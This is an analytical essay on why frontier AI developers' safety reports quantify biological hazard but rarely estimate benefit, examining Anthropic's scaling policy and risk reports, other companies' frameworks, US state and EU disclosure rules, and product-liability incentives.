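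Developers may leave benefit out of safety reports partly because readers are less likely to trust claims about it. A developer that reports its model outscoring virologists gives regulators a reason to intervene and customers a reason to expect restrictions, so readers have some grounds to believe a result that works against the developer's interests. A claim that the model will speed up vaccine research has no such drawback for the developer. If it appears beside the hazard results, in a document that also defends the decision to release the model, readers may suspect that the company inflated the benefit to excuse the risk.

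The idea that developers leave out benefit because they worry about looking promotional is an inference from their incentives. OpenAI's stated reason in 2023 was to encourage safety work, which is compatible with that worry but different from it. The inference also has two problems. Developers already print flattering comparisons with rivals' models in their reports, so they can't be very anxious about looking promotional. They also use outside testers to assess hazard, and could make claims of benefit more credible by asking outside laboratories to assess them too.

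Critics of the industry see the opposite incentive. They argue that publicity about danger is good advertising, because a model that could help a weapons programme must be very capable. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing over Claude Mythos Preview, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to this suspicion, and points out that Anthropic called Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public, then released a version with guardrails to everyone two months later.

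Neither complaint is strong evidence of motive. Altman runs a direct competitor, and both complaints were mainly about hacking skills, not biology. The timing also fits Anthropic's account that it had always hoped to release such a model once its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic admitted that its biology safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. A company that only wanted publicity could have issued the warning without weakening its product for paying biologists. However, restricting the full version may have made people without access want it more.

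Hazard reporting can publicize a model even when that isn't the aim. OpenAI acknowledged a similar effect in its 2022 document on DALL·E 2, warning that merely demonstrating the technology could lead others to invest more in it. In its launch post, Anthropic justifies the restrictions on Fable 5 by citing Mythos 5's success on the virus-shell test. The same sentence describes the result as a promising sign for gene therapy and an illustration of the risk. A gene-therapy company that reads this warning also learns that the model may be worth buying, without Anthropic having to estimate any benefit.

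## Release rules that count hazard and leave benefit out

Companies' rules for releasing a model mostly don't call for considering the claims of benefit made in launch posts. A company tests for hazard to decide which safeguards a model needs, and the model's likely value to biologists or patients doesn't affect that decision. Anthropic has made a partial exception since February 2026, so its case can be used to check whether the rules are the reason companies don't estimate benefit.

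### The threshold rule, step by step

Anthropic has since replaced Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), but the rule is easier to follow there than in later versions. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. For weapons, the procedure amounted to this:

1. Compare the new model with the last one that had a full assessment. If it isn't notably more capable, stop testing and keep the current safeguards. ("Notably" meant a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with better training methods, or six months of accumulated improvements.)
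2. Otherwise, work out the most likely ways someone could misuse the model, and test a version without its safety training on the skills they would need.
3. If the results show that the model is well below the capability threshold, release it with basic safeguards.
4. If they don't, act as though the model has crossed the threshold. Add the stronger safeguards that go with it, and check that the model is well below the next threshold up.
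5. If the safeguards meet the required standard, release the model. If they don't, use a stopgap, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model in that field. If no stopgap is good enough, withdraw the model.

Anthropic added safeguards when it lacked a convincing case that a model wasn't dangerous, even without proof that it was. Benefit isn't an input at any step, so doubt about it has no effect. A model that could halve the time it takes to develop a vaccine would get the same safeguards as one used mainly to write poetry, if their virology results were the same.

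The policy left a little room for benefit. Anthropic wrote that it had weighed the risks and benefits of frontier development when it drew up the standards, though it gave no figures. If several stopgaps were equally safe, it would pick the one that changed customers' experience least. It also accepted that hacking skills might not need stronger safeguards, because defenders could use them too. For biological and similar weapons, it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". Even the allowance for defensive uses covers only benefits that reduce the same harm, so a treatment for cystic fibrosis wouldn't have counted against the risk of an epidemic.

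### The expected-value alternative

An expected-value rule would compare the two sides directly and release the model if

benefit > probability × loss

Here the benefit is the number of lives the release would save, the loss is the number of lives a catastrophe would take, and the probability is the chance that the release causes a catastrophe that wouldn't have happened anyway.

Suppose that the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, that the release would save 200, and that experts put the probability somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. (All these figures are invented.)

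| Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Lives saved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 200 | release |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 200 | release |
| 1 in 50,000 | 200 | 200 | tie |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | hold back |

So the experts' range doesn't settle whether to release, and neither does a simple summary of it. The middle row, 1 in 100,000, is the midpoint in orders of magnitude and gives 100 expected deaths, which favours release. But if every order of magnitude in the range is equally likely, the average is about 215 expected deaths, which narrowly favours holding back. This average is higher because the high probabilities raise it much more than the low ones lower it. Both comparisons also assume that the benefit is known to be 200 lives. If it could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000, only the top row leads to the same decision across that whole range.

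Estimates of the real threat are even less precise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August document, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the company's figures for a novel weapon much worse than COVID-19. Anthropic put the chance that a given actor makes a serious attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what the same figures would give for ten actors.

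The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, compared with 100 times in the invented example. Mowshowitz also thinks that the figures are too low, especially for accidental release, and that the top of the range is a poor upper limit when the underlying model is this uncertain. Even a precise figure wouldn't be enough for the formula, which uses only the part of the probability that comes from releasing a particular model.

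In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic explained that it sometimes roughly estimates expected damages, meaning the probability of each harm times its size, to choose which threats to prioritise. It doesn't describe doing the same for benefits.

The formula is more useful for choosing between safeguards than for simply deciding whether to release a model. At a probability of 1 in 20,000, there are 500 expected deaths against the same 200 lives saved, so releasing the model without safeguards is clearly a bad idea. If classifiers cut the risk by 90% and the benefit by 15%, expected deaths fall to 50 and lives saved to 170, a net gain of 120 lives. If the company then makes the classifiers stricter, preventing another 10 expected deaths but losing research that would have saved another 30 lives, the net gain falls to 100. A threshold rule doesn't distinguish between the two sets of classifiers,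 because both meet the standard.

A company would also need to estimate how often its safeguards fail. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company found no evidence of misuse, and the exchanges were with contractors, not the general public. But a calculation would have to include failures like this one, which are easy to leave out when the question is whether the safeguards meet a standard on paper.

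### Reasons to leave benefit out deliberately

A hazard-only rule may look like an unfinished expected-value rule, but there are good reasons to prefer it.

One reason release rules count only hazard is the size of the possible losses. A company that releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe will almost certainly see nothing go wrong, as it would if the risk were 1 in a million, so it will hardly ever discover a bad estimate before a catastrophe happens. Mistakes about benefit do much less harm and are easier to correct. If a model saves 20 lives instead of the expected 200, the company can find out and adjust.

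The formula also leaves out consent, because it only adds up lives. Most of the people who would die in an engineered epidemic are not the company's customers, and many live where few people use its products. Nobody asked them whether they would accept a small chance of death in exchange for faster drug discovery. On many moral views, a large total benefit to some people doesn't justify imposing a grave risk on others without their agreement.

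The most practical reason to leave benefit out is that the company would estimate it itself while waiting to launch a product. In the invented example, it could turn any verdict into "release" by raising the estimated benefit from 200 lives to 1,100, and an outsider would struggle to show that 1,100 was wrong. A threshold fixed in advance leaves less to argue about. Mowshowitz argues similarly that companies should honour their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people rushing towards a release will find rationalisations.

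But thresholds give less protection than this suggests, because the company also writes them. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic revised it on May 26 to follow the threat more closely, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of the policy. The threshold now covers models that can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to such a weapon, which is harder to reach. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 the next month, and in August it judged that none of its models had crossed the new threshold. Mowshowitz considers the revised version reasonable as the main scenario, but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon and no longer takes such thresholds literally. Mowshowitz would expect the company to change a threshold if a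 model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed even if it was technically below the threshold.

### What a hazard-only rule gets wrong

The main problem with these rules is that they treat models with the same hazard alike, even when their benefits are very different. Suppose two models are equally good at virology. One is also excellent at designing antibiotics, and releasing it would save 2,000 lives a year. The other is a general chatbot whose release would save five. (These figures are also invented.) The risk may be worth taking to save 2,000 lives a year but not to save five, in which case at least one of the models gets the wrong safeguards.

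A defender could answer that rules often work this way. Whoever sets a speed limit has to weigh journey times against crashes, but a driver can't then escape a fine by explaining how valuable the trip was. Anthropic likewise says it weighed risks and benefits when it wrote the standards, which it then applies without weighing them again. Vetted laboratories may use a model with fewer restrictions, much as ambulances may break the speed limit.

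This is probably the best defence of the threshold rule, but it only works if whoever set the threshold weighed hazard against benefit well. Traffic authorities can count crashes and revise a speed limit. Anthropic hasn't published the hazards and benefits it weighed, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold should have changed when a more useful generation of models arrived.

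Delaying a release also has a downside. If a model would save 200 lives a year, holding it back for three months loses about 50, assuming nothing else would have saved them. The delay is worthwhile if safeguards developed in that time cut expected deaths from 500 to 50, but not if they cut them from 50 to 45. Without an estimate of benefit, the company can't tell these cases apart.

The argument from consent also applies to patients, since someone who dies because a drug arrived a year late didn't agree to the delay. Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. That may justify giving deaths from misuse more weight, but it doesn't justify ignoring deaths from delay.

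### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other large developers have similar frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework presents safeguards as a way to make the beneficial uses of AI possible. But OpenAI may deploy a model that reaches High capability only if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and a large expected benefit doesn't relax that test. The framework does let OpenAI lower its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, but this exception is based on marginal risk. OpenAI followed the same pattern with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when it used the model's scores against hazard levels to determine the safeguards.

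When Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, it acknowledged that tighter security could slow innovation and limit access, and said it wanted to strike a balance. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels needs a safety case before general release. This is a written argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company can't make up for a weakness in that argument by citing diseases the model might help cure.

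Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, gives the potential benefits to society as the reason for developing advanced AI, but its thresholds concern catastrophic outcomes. Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic outcome, and would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled such an outcome and that it couldn't make safer. In these versions, none of the three companies gives a method for estimating benefit or says how much benefit would change a decision.

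### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Anthropic departed from this pattern in February 2026, when it promised in version 3.0 of its policy that its new risk reports would give its reasoning on whether the risks of its models "are justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". Version 3.4, in force since July, retains this promise and calls the result a risk-benefit determination.

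| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic weighs benefit | when it writes the standards | in each risk report, every three to six months |
| What it must publish about benefit | nothing | whether, and if so why, benefits justify the identified risks |
| If safeguards fall short | restrict deployment | no equivalent general rule; delays promised in two situations that depend on rivals |
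| Who makes the decision | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | the same two, with approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |

The third row helps explain the second. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. In version 3.4, Anthropic argues that it can't promise to meet its full safety recommendations alone, because the world could end up less safe if a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on. The promised delays apply only to models capable enough to automate AI research, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases and still commits to maintaining its existing protections against known biological weapons. A company that might go ahead with less certainty about safety needs another justification for doing so, and benefit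 is the natural one.

The instructions for the determination are one sentence long. Anthropic must do a fuller benefits analysis only if it both decides that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing. Even then, the considerations it lists are its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy, with no mention of medicine or biology.

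#### The February report

Anthropic spends about four pages of the February report on three groups of benefits. It says it can put extra effort into especially beneficial uses of AI, including life sciences, education and healthcare. It also says it can develop safety practices that other companies may copy, and inform governments and the public about AI's capabilities and risks.

Some of the examples are biological. Anthropic had built tools for analysing genomic data, which it believed were letting Claude make significant contributions to genomics research, and connectors that let Claude search the scientific literature. More than 10,000 scientists had actively used the connectors in the previous 28 days. The only other figure for beneficial uses is a discount of 70% to 75% for non-profits. The number of scientists shows that people found the connectors worth trying, but not whether anyone's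 research went faster, and the discount is only a measure of price.

The determination is very short. Anthropic judged the risks low and concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because it kept the company "in position to carry out a number of potentially beneficial activities". The benefit it counted was therefore mainly that of Anthropic being a leading AI company. The conclusion covers all its models together, and would have been the same if Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, had been much better or much worse at biology.

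Anthropic also counted only its "differential impacts", beyond those of the AI industry as a whole. If Claude helps a laboratory find a drug that it would have found just as quickly with a rival's model, the drug doesn't count. This is a sensible way to avoid taking credit for everything AI does, and it partly explains why the section contains so little biology. But for risk, Anthropic assesses both what its systems add to the risk from other developers and what the risk would be if the whole industry had models and practices like its own. It doesn't attempt the second assessment for benefit.

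In the chapter on novel weapons, an expected benefit in biology did affect a safeguard. At the time, Anthropic aimed its strongest classifiers at known weapons. It had not extended them to every use that might help with a novel one, because doing so "could have serious costs to society" by holding back life-science research. It wasn't sure that any route to very low risk would justify that loss. Anthropic did not estimate how much research was at stake.

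Four months later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that diverted most biology and chemistry questions to an older model. Fable 5 was much more capable, so the stricter policy may well have been right. But because Anthropic had never quantified the research it wanted to protect, readers can't tell how much of that research it was willing to give up, or how much additional hazard prompted the change.

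In the same chapter, Anthropic counts another useful skill, solving bioinformatics puzzles, as a hazard but doesn't list it among the benefits. Opus 4.6 scored 0.615 on a set of these puzzles, against a human baseline of 0.573.

#### The August report

By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It had also raised its rating of the risk from known biological and chemical weapons, from "very low but not negligible" in February to low. Anthropic said its models still passed the societal cost-benefit test, but acknowledged that this could change as they became more capable. It has not said how high the risk would have to be, or how small the benefit, for a model to fail.

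Mowshowitz's summary of the benefits in the August report includes a delayed and limited release of Mythos Preview, refusals to support surveillance and autonomous weapons, support for several safety laws, research on alignment and model welfare, publishing information about risk, attention to job losses and, last, "beneficial deployments work". Only that last item would obviously cover biology, and the summary has no figure for any of them. Several items, such as robust safeguards and openness about risk, are precautions against harm from AI.

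Anthropic's reports weaken the idea that release rules explain the missing estimates. If companies leave out benefit only because no rule calls for it, a rule that does should produce an estimate. Anthropic wrote such a rule, but the two reports it published under it gave a list of beneficial work and a favourable verdict instead of an estimate. The test isn't conclusive, because Anthropic rated the risks low both times, and a small benefit is enough to outweigh a small risk. In February it said the benefits section might become more important if risks rose. The ratings have since risen, but the published case for benefit doesn't seem to have become any more precise.

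The determination also has limited force. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy and the first risk report, concludes that the report isn't "an automatic forcing function", though it does inform release decisions. A threshold at least specifies a result that requires action, whereas no result in the benefits section would require Anthropic to release a model, widen access to it or withdraw it.

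#### What reviewers have examined

Outside reviewers have concentrated on risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that Anthropic had judged the model's abilities mainly from an internal survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered one section of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

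The policy also directs external reviewers toward risk. Anthropic lists four main topics for them: whether there is enough information to assess the risks, how strong the reasoning is, where they disagree with key claims, and how to reduce the risks further. A reviewer could dispute the risk-benefit verdict as a key claim, but Anthropic doesn't specifically ask about it. It looks for reviewers with experience testing for dangerous capabilities, who may know little about how drugs reach patients.

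Outside critics would also have less to work with on the cost-benefit verdict than on misalignment. In August, Anthropic divided its misalignment case into eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, so a critic can reject one and see which conclusions depend on it. Mowshowitz accepts some of these claims and disputes others. To the cost-benefit verdict, he can offer only a general reaction, "They would think that." He sees some merit in the listed benefits and in both sides of the argument, but says Anthropic obviously can't be objective about its own case. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. Mowshowitz recommends that it request one next time.

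#### Better evidence in another document

Anthropic published more concrete evidence of benefit separately, in its annual *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which measures its progress against its charter. Anthropic reports that Claude designed new protein binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. This early stage of drug design usually takes specialists weeks or months per target. Claude also helped the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa with situation reports during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The office had been spending up to a day on each report and now finishes one in less than an hour.

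In Burkina Faso, a team working with the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The dashboards showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. They also showed that of over 6,000 women who attended prenatal appointments, only 1,762 had a health worker with them at the birth. The team is investigating why.

These examples come much closer to showing benefit than a benchmark score does. The Ebola example includes a before-and-after comparison of staff hours, but Anthropic doesn't say whether faster reports led to faster treatment. The Burkina Faso figures describe problems the team can now see, not illnesses or deaths it has prevented. None of the examples separates Claude's contribution from what another model would have done, which is the standard Anthropic set for itself in February. Evidence like this could still be a starting point for a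 risk-benefit determination, which could cover how many hours the response teams saved, what they did with that time, and whether a version of Claude with stricter biology safeguards would have helped as much.

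## What disclosure law and liability encourage companies to publish

Anthropic's own rule called for a verdict on benefit but didn't lead to an estimate, so the reason none was published may lie outside the company. A developer's lawyers might advise it to publish what the law requires in a model report and leave out anything that a court or regulator could later use against it. The new disclosure laws require information about catastrophic risk but not about benefit, and a published estimate of benefit could cause legal trouble. But the laws are too recent to have started the imbalance, and in some lawsuits evidence of benefit would help the developer.

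### What the disclosure laws require

Three US states have passed similar laws. California's SB 53, the first in the country, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027.

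The three laws define catastrophic risk in virtually identical terms, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the listed routes. The definition includes a narrow form of marginal risk, because it excludes information that people can already get from sources other than foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). A developer therefore can't discount a dangerous answer just because a rival's chatbot would also give it.

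The AI Act is the binding law in the European Union. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with it. The Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
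|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | published July 2025 |
| What large developers must publish about catastrophic risk | a safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | the same | the same, with machine-readable summaries, plus a yearly audit report with redactions | summaries of the framework and model report, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
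| Must they publish evidence of benefit? | no | no | no | no |
| May they publish it? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Closest required item | intended uses | intended uses | intended uses | expected uses, and how the company decided to proceed (both for the regulator) |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | none in the code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

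The state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of revenue, while the maximum European fine is at least 3%. So if fines shape what companies write, the European rules should have more influence.

#### The state laws

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires developers to publish a few details with each new frontier model: their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also publish risk summaries. Developers can put all of this in a system card, and New York and Illinois have the same arrangement.

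Of the items on the list, intended uses come closest to describing benefit, but they don't measure it. A company could probably satisfy the requirement by writing "research, coding and general questions", however much or little the model helped with any of them.

Lawmakers in California and New York acknowledged AI's benefits but didn't add them to the list of things companies must report. California's findings mention advances in medicine, and add that intervention "should balance the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) keeps the finding about medicine but drops the one about balance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains neither finding.

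An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a light-touch law that uses transparency to ensure safety and accountability. Lawmakers sensibly concentrated on what companies might prefer not to publish, because companies already have an incentive to advertise what their models do well. Food-safety laws similarly require restaurants to display hygiene ratings but leave them to advertise their own cooking.

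All three states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. They have no similar ban for statements about benefits, which they leave to general advertising law. So under these laws a developer faces more legal risk for understating a hazard than for overstating a benefit. A claim that benefits justify a catastrophic risk might be an exception, since a court could treat it as a statement about how the developer manages that risk.

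Developers can publish more than the law requires. California and Illinois encourage disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practice. In New York, the new office that will run the RAISE Act can consider further publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It might ask developers how often their safeguards block legitimate research, because that describes how the safeguards perform. An estimate of lives saved would be harder to fit under the law's stated purpose.

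Illinois's audit requirement may reinforce the focus on risk. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they have complied with the Act's publication rules. The auditor will examine the framework and risk summaries closely, but will have no estimate of benefit to examine because the Act doesn't require one. Companies may therefore put more effort into the audited parts of their reports, though nobody can yet observe whether they do.

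#### The European code

Companies that sign the European code promise to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The risks they consider must always include biological weapons. They may express the estimate in words, such as "moderate", or as a range of probabilities and financial damage. They may release the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies set the acceptable level themselves, in advance.

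The code has no step for weighing benefit against risk. It lists only the minimum a company must consider, so a company could try to include benefit in its criteria. It would have to justify how those criteria kept the risk acceptable.

The code's introductory recitals encourage companies to develop safeguards that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". To find out whether a safeguard achieves this, a company would need to test the model on useful biology with the safeguard on and off. The code doesn't require this comparison, and Anthropic didn't publish one for biology in its September report.

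The most promising place for a company to discuss benefit is the report it must give the EU's AI Office before release. The report must explain how the company decided to proceed, and that explanation ought to include expected benefit if it influenced the decision. The company must also describe the conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold, a description Reed and colleagues found missing from three public reports in 2025. But the public gets at most a summary of the risk results and safeguards, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information.

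#### Which came first

The imbalance is older than these laws. OpenAI organised its GPT-4 report around risks in March 2023, more than two years before California's governor signed SB 53. California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already made safety frameworks standard practice voluntarily, but complained that some companies reported too little or too inconsistently. So the law mainly followed what companies were already publishing.

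The required content is also a small part of what companies publish. Anthropic's September report includes a model's score in organic chemistry and a discussion of its possible welfare, though no state law requires either. A company that publishes more than 200 pages could add two on expected benefit without breaking any of these rules. The laws may make the present format harder to change, as companies build compliance routines around it, but they can't be why companies adopted it.

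### NIST's advice on benefits

Since January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has advised organisations that build or use AI to examine and document the potential benefits of a system's intended functions. This is one of many recommendations in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, which also advises them to assess the likelihood and size of a system's beneficial and harmful effects.

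So a risk standard can cover benefit. NIST meant its framework for all kinds of AI, including systems for sorting job applications or reading X-rays, where an organisation usually has a particular purpose and can ask whether the system achieves it. A frontier model has thousands of uses, most of which its developer won't know about in advance.

NIST's advice on frontier models is more one-sided. Its draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) is about people using models to cause harm. Its main objectives range from anticipating misuse to being open about misuse risk, and none is to measure benefit. Since both documents come from NIST, the difference seems to reflect the second one's narrower subject, much as it does in companies' own safety reports.

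NIST's general framework could in theory affect model reports through state law. California requires large developers to describe their approach to incorporating national standards into their safety frameworks. A company that treated NIST's framework as one of those standards might have to say something about how it documents benefits. But the law defines a safety framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the company could reasonably adopt only NIST's advice on risk.

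### How an estimate of benefit could create exposure

Laws that don't mention AI could make a developer more cautious. Three areas of US law matter most here: advertising, medical devices and securities.

#### Advertising

A company must have a reasonable basis for an objective advertising claim before making it. The Federal Trade Commission generally expects competent and reliable scientific evidence for claims about health.

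Disclosure law and liability encourage companies to publish test scores rather than estimates of benefit. A developer that reports a model's score for fixing laboratory protocols can support the claim with the test results. If it claimed that the model would bring a vaccine to patients six months sooner, it would need evidence about clinical trials, regulators and what the vaccine's developers would have done without the model.

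Precise figures can attract attention from regulators. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals AI software for summarising patients' records. The company had advertised a rate of severe errors of less than 1 in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, but agreed to explain how it calculates any such figures it uses in marketing.

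The problem with this explanation is that AI companies already make their boldest claims in advertising, such as Anthropic's claim in its June launch post of a tenfold speed-up for parts of drug design. Legal exposure is probably greatest there, because a launch post is much more obviously an advertisement than a technical report is. A company that worried mainly about advertising law would remove the tenfold figure from the post, or put it in the report with a careful account of the method.

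#### Medical devices

Software can be a medical device under US law if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Regulators can infer that intention from what the maker says about the software. A device may need authorisation before sale, which would be a serious problem for a company that releases a new model every few months.

Claims about laboratory research carry much less of this risk than claims about patients. To take two invented examples, "Biologists using the model finished their protein designs 30% sooner" describes a research tool, while "The model will help doctors catch 5,000 more cancers a year" sounds like a claim about a diagnostic product. The state disclosure laws complicate this slightly, because a regulator could also use the published list of intended uses as evidence of the developer's intent.

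The rules on devices discourage companies from estimating effects on patients, but do little to discourage estimates of research time saved. Yet the reports contain almost no estimates of time saved, apart from the one in the hazard section of Anthropic's November report.

#### Investors

Securities law prohibits companies from misleading investors about material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important. An estimate of benefit can be material because investors can use it to predict sales. If a developer announces that its model will save the average drug company $50 million a year, investors will expect drug companies to pay a lot for it.

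US law gives listed companies some protection for predictions that they label as predictions and accompany with meaningful warnings. That protection doesn't cover an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public. A developer preparing for one would therefore have extra reason to be careful with optimistic forecasts.

A benefit figure measured on Mythos 5.1 might mislead investors if most customers could buy only Fable 5.1. Investors also need to know about hazards, since a catastrophe or a forced withdrawal of the model would be expensive. Securities law gives a company reason to be accurate about both benefits and hazards, and doesn't obviously favour publishing one over the other.

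### When evidence of benefit helps in court

Product liability creates the opposite incentive. Someone injured by a product may sue its maker for defective design. Many US courts decide such cases with a risk-utility test, in which they consider whether the design's risks outweigh its usefulness, usually by comparing it with a safer alternative. For example, a kitchen knife can cut people badly, but one too blunt to cut anyone wouldn't be much use in a kitchen.

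If an attacker gets help from a model and the victims argue that stricter classifiers would have prevented it, the developer might reply that those classifiers would also have blocked thousands of legitimate requests from hospital laboratories. This defence would be much stronger if the developer had measured how many legitimate requests the classifiers would have blocked and what research would have suffered. Showing only that the model is useful to biologists would be a weak defence, because a version with stricter classifiers might have been nearly as useful.

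Evidence of benefit could be essential in California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters. Under a rule from *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 case about a forklift, a manufacturer may have to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury. A developer that had never measured benefit would be poorly prepared to prove this.

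In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, explains that liability under this kind of law is meant to penalise companies whose products are less safe than they should be, given the cost of making them safer. A developer then has an incentive to find out how much a safeguard reduces risk and how much useful work it prevents.

This is hard to apply to AI, partly because courts haven't settled when software, or a chatbot's answer, counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed, but that was an early ruling about a consumer app. A developer would also argue that the attacker, not the model, caused the harm, and New York's law expressly leaves room for this argument. Neither that law nor the version of the Illinois bill that passed between the chambers of the General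 Assembly gives victims a new right to sue, but both preserve duties and remedies under other laws.

A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, explicitly covers software. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, so evidence of benefit bears less directly on liability than it does under a risk-utility test.

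The risk-utility test gives a developer a reason to measure benefit, but not much reason to include the result in a model report, because the developer could collect evidence for its defence without publishing it. If it did measure benefit, the plaintiff's lawyers could probably obtain the analysis before trial, including any parts that made the company look bad.

### How mock jurors treated cost-benefit analysis

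Even a careful analysis may anger a jury. The best evidence comes from experiments about cars. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave accident scenarios to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. In some scenarios, the car company had analysed whether a safety improvement was worth its cost, and the type of analysis varied.

Viscusi found that jurors were more likely to award punitive damages (extra money intended to punish a company) against a company that had weighed safety against cost than against one that had never considered the question. Even a sound analysis gave the company no protection.

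Jurors in the experiment also penalised a company more heavily when its analysis put a higher monetary value on preventing a death, in line with government practice. Government agencies use such values to decide whether a safety rule is worthwhile, and a higher value justifies more spending on safety. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi attributes the heavier penalties to anchoring, in which people who see a large number tend to start from it when choosing their own. If one company values a life at $1 million and another at $5 million (invented figures), the second puts more weight on safety but gives the jury a larger number to start from.

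Viscusi had in mind a 1999 case in which a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. He writes that the award arose partly because the company had explicitly analysed fire risks and the cost of changing the design. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

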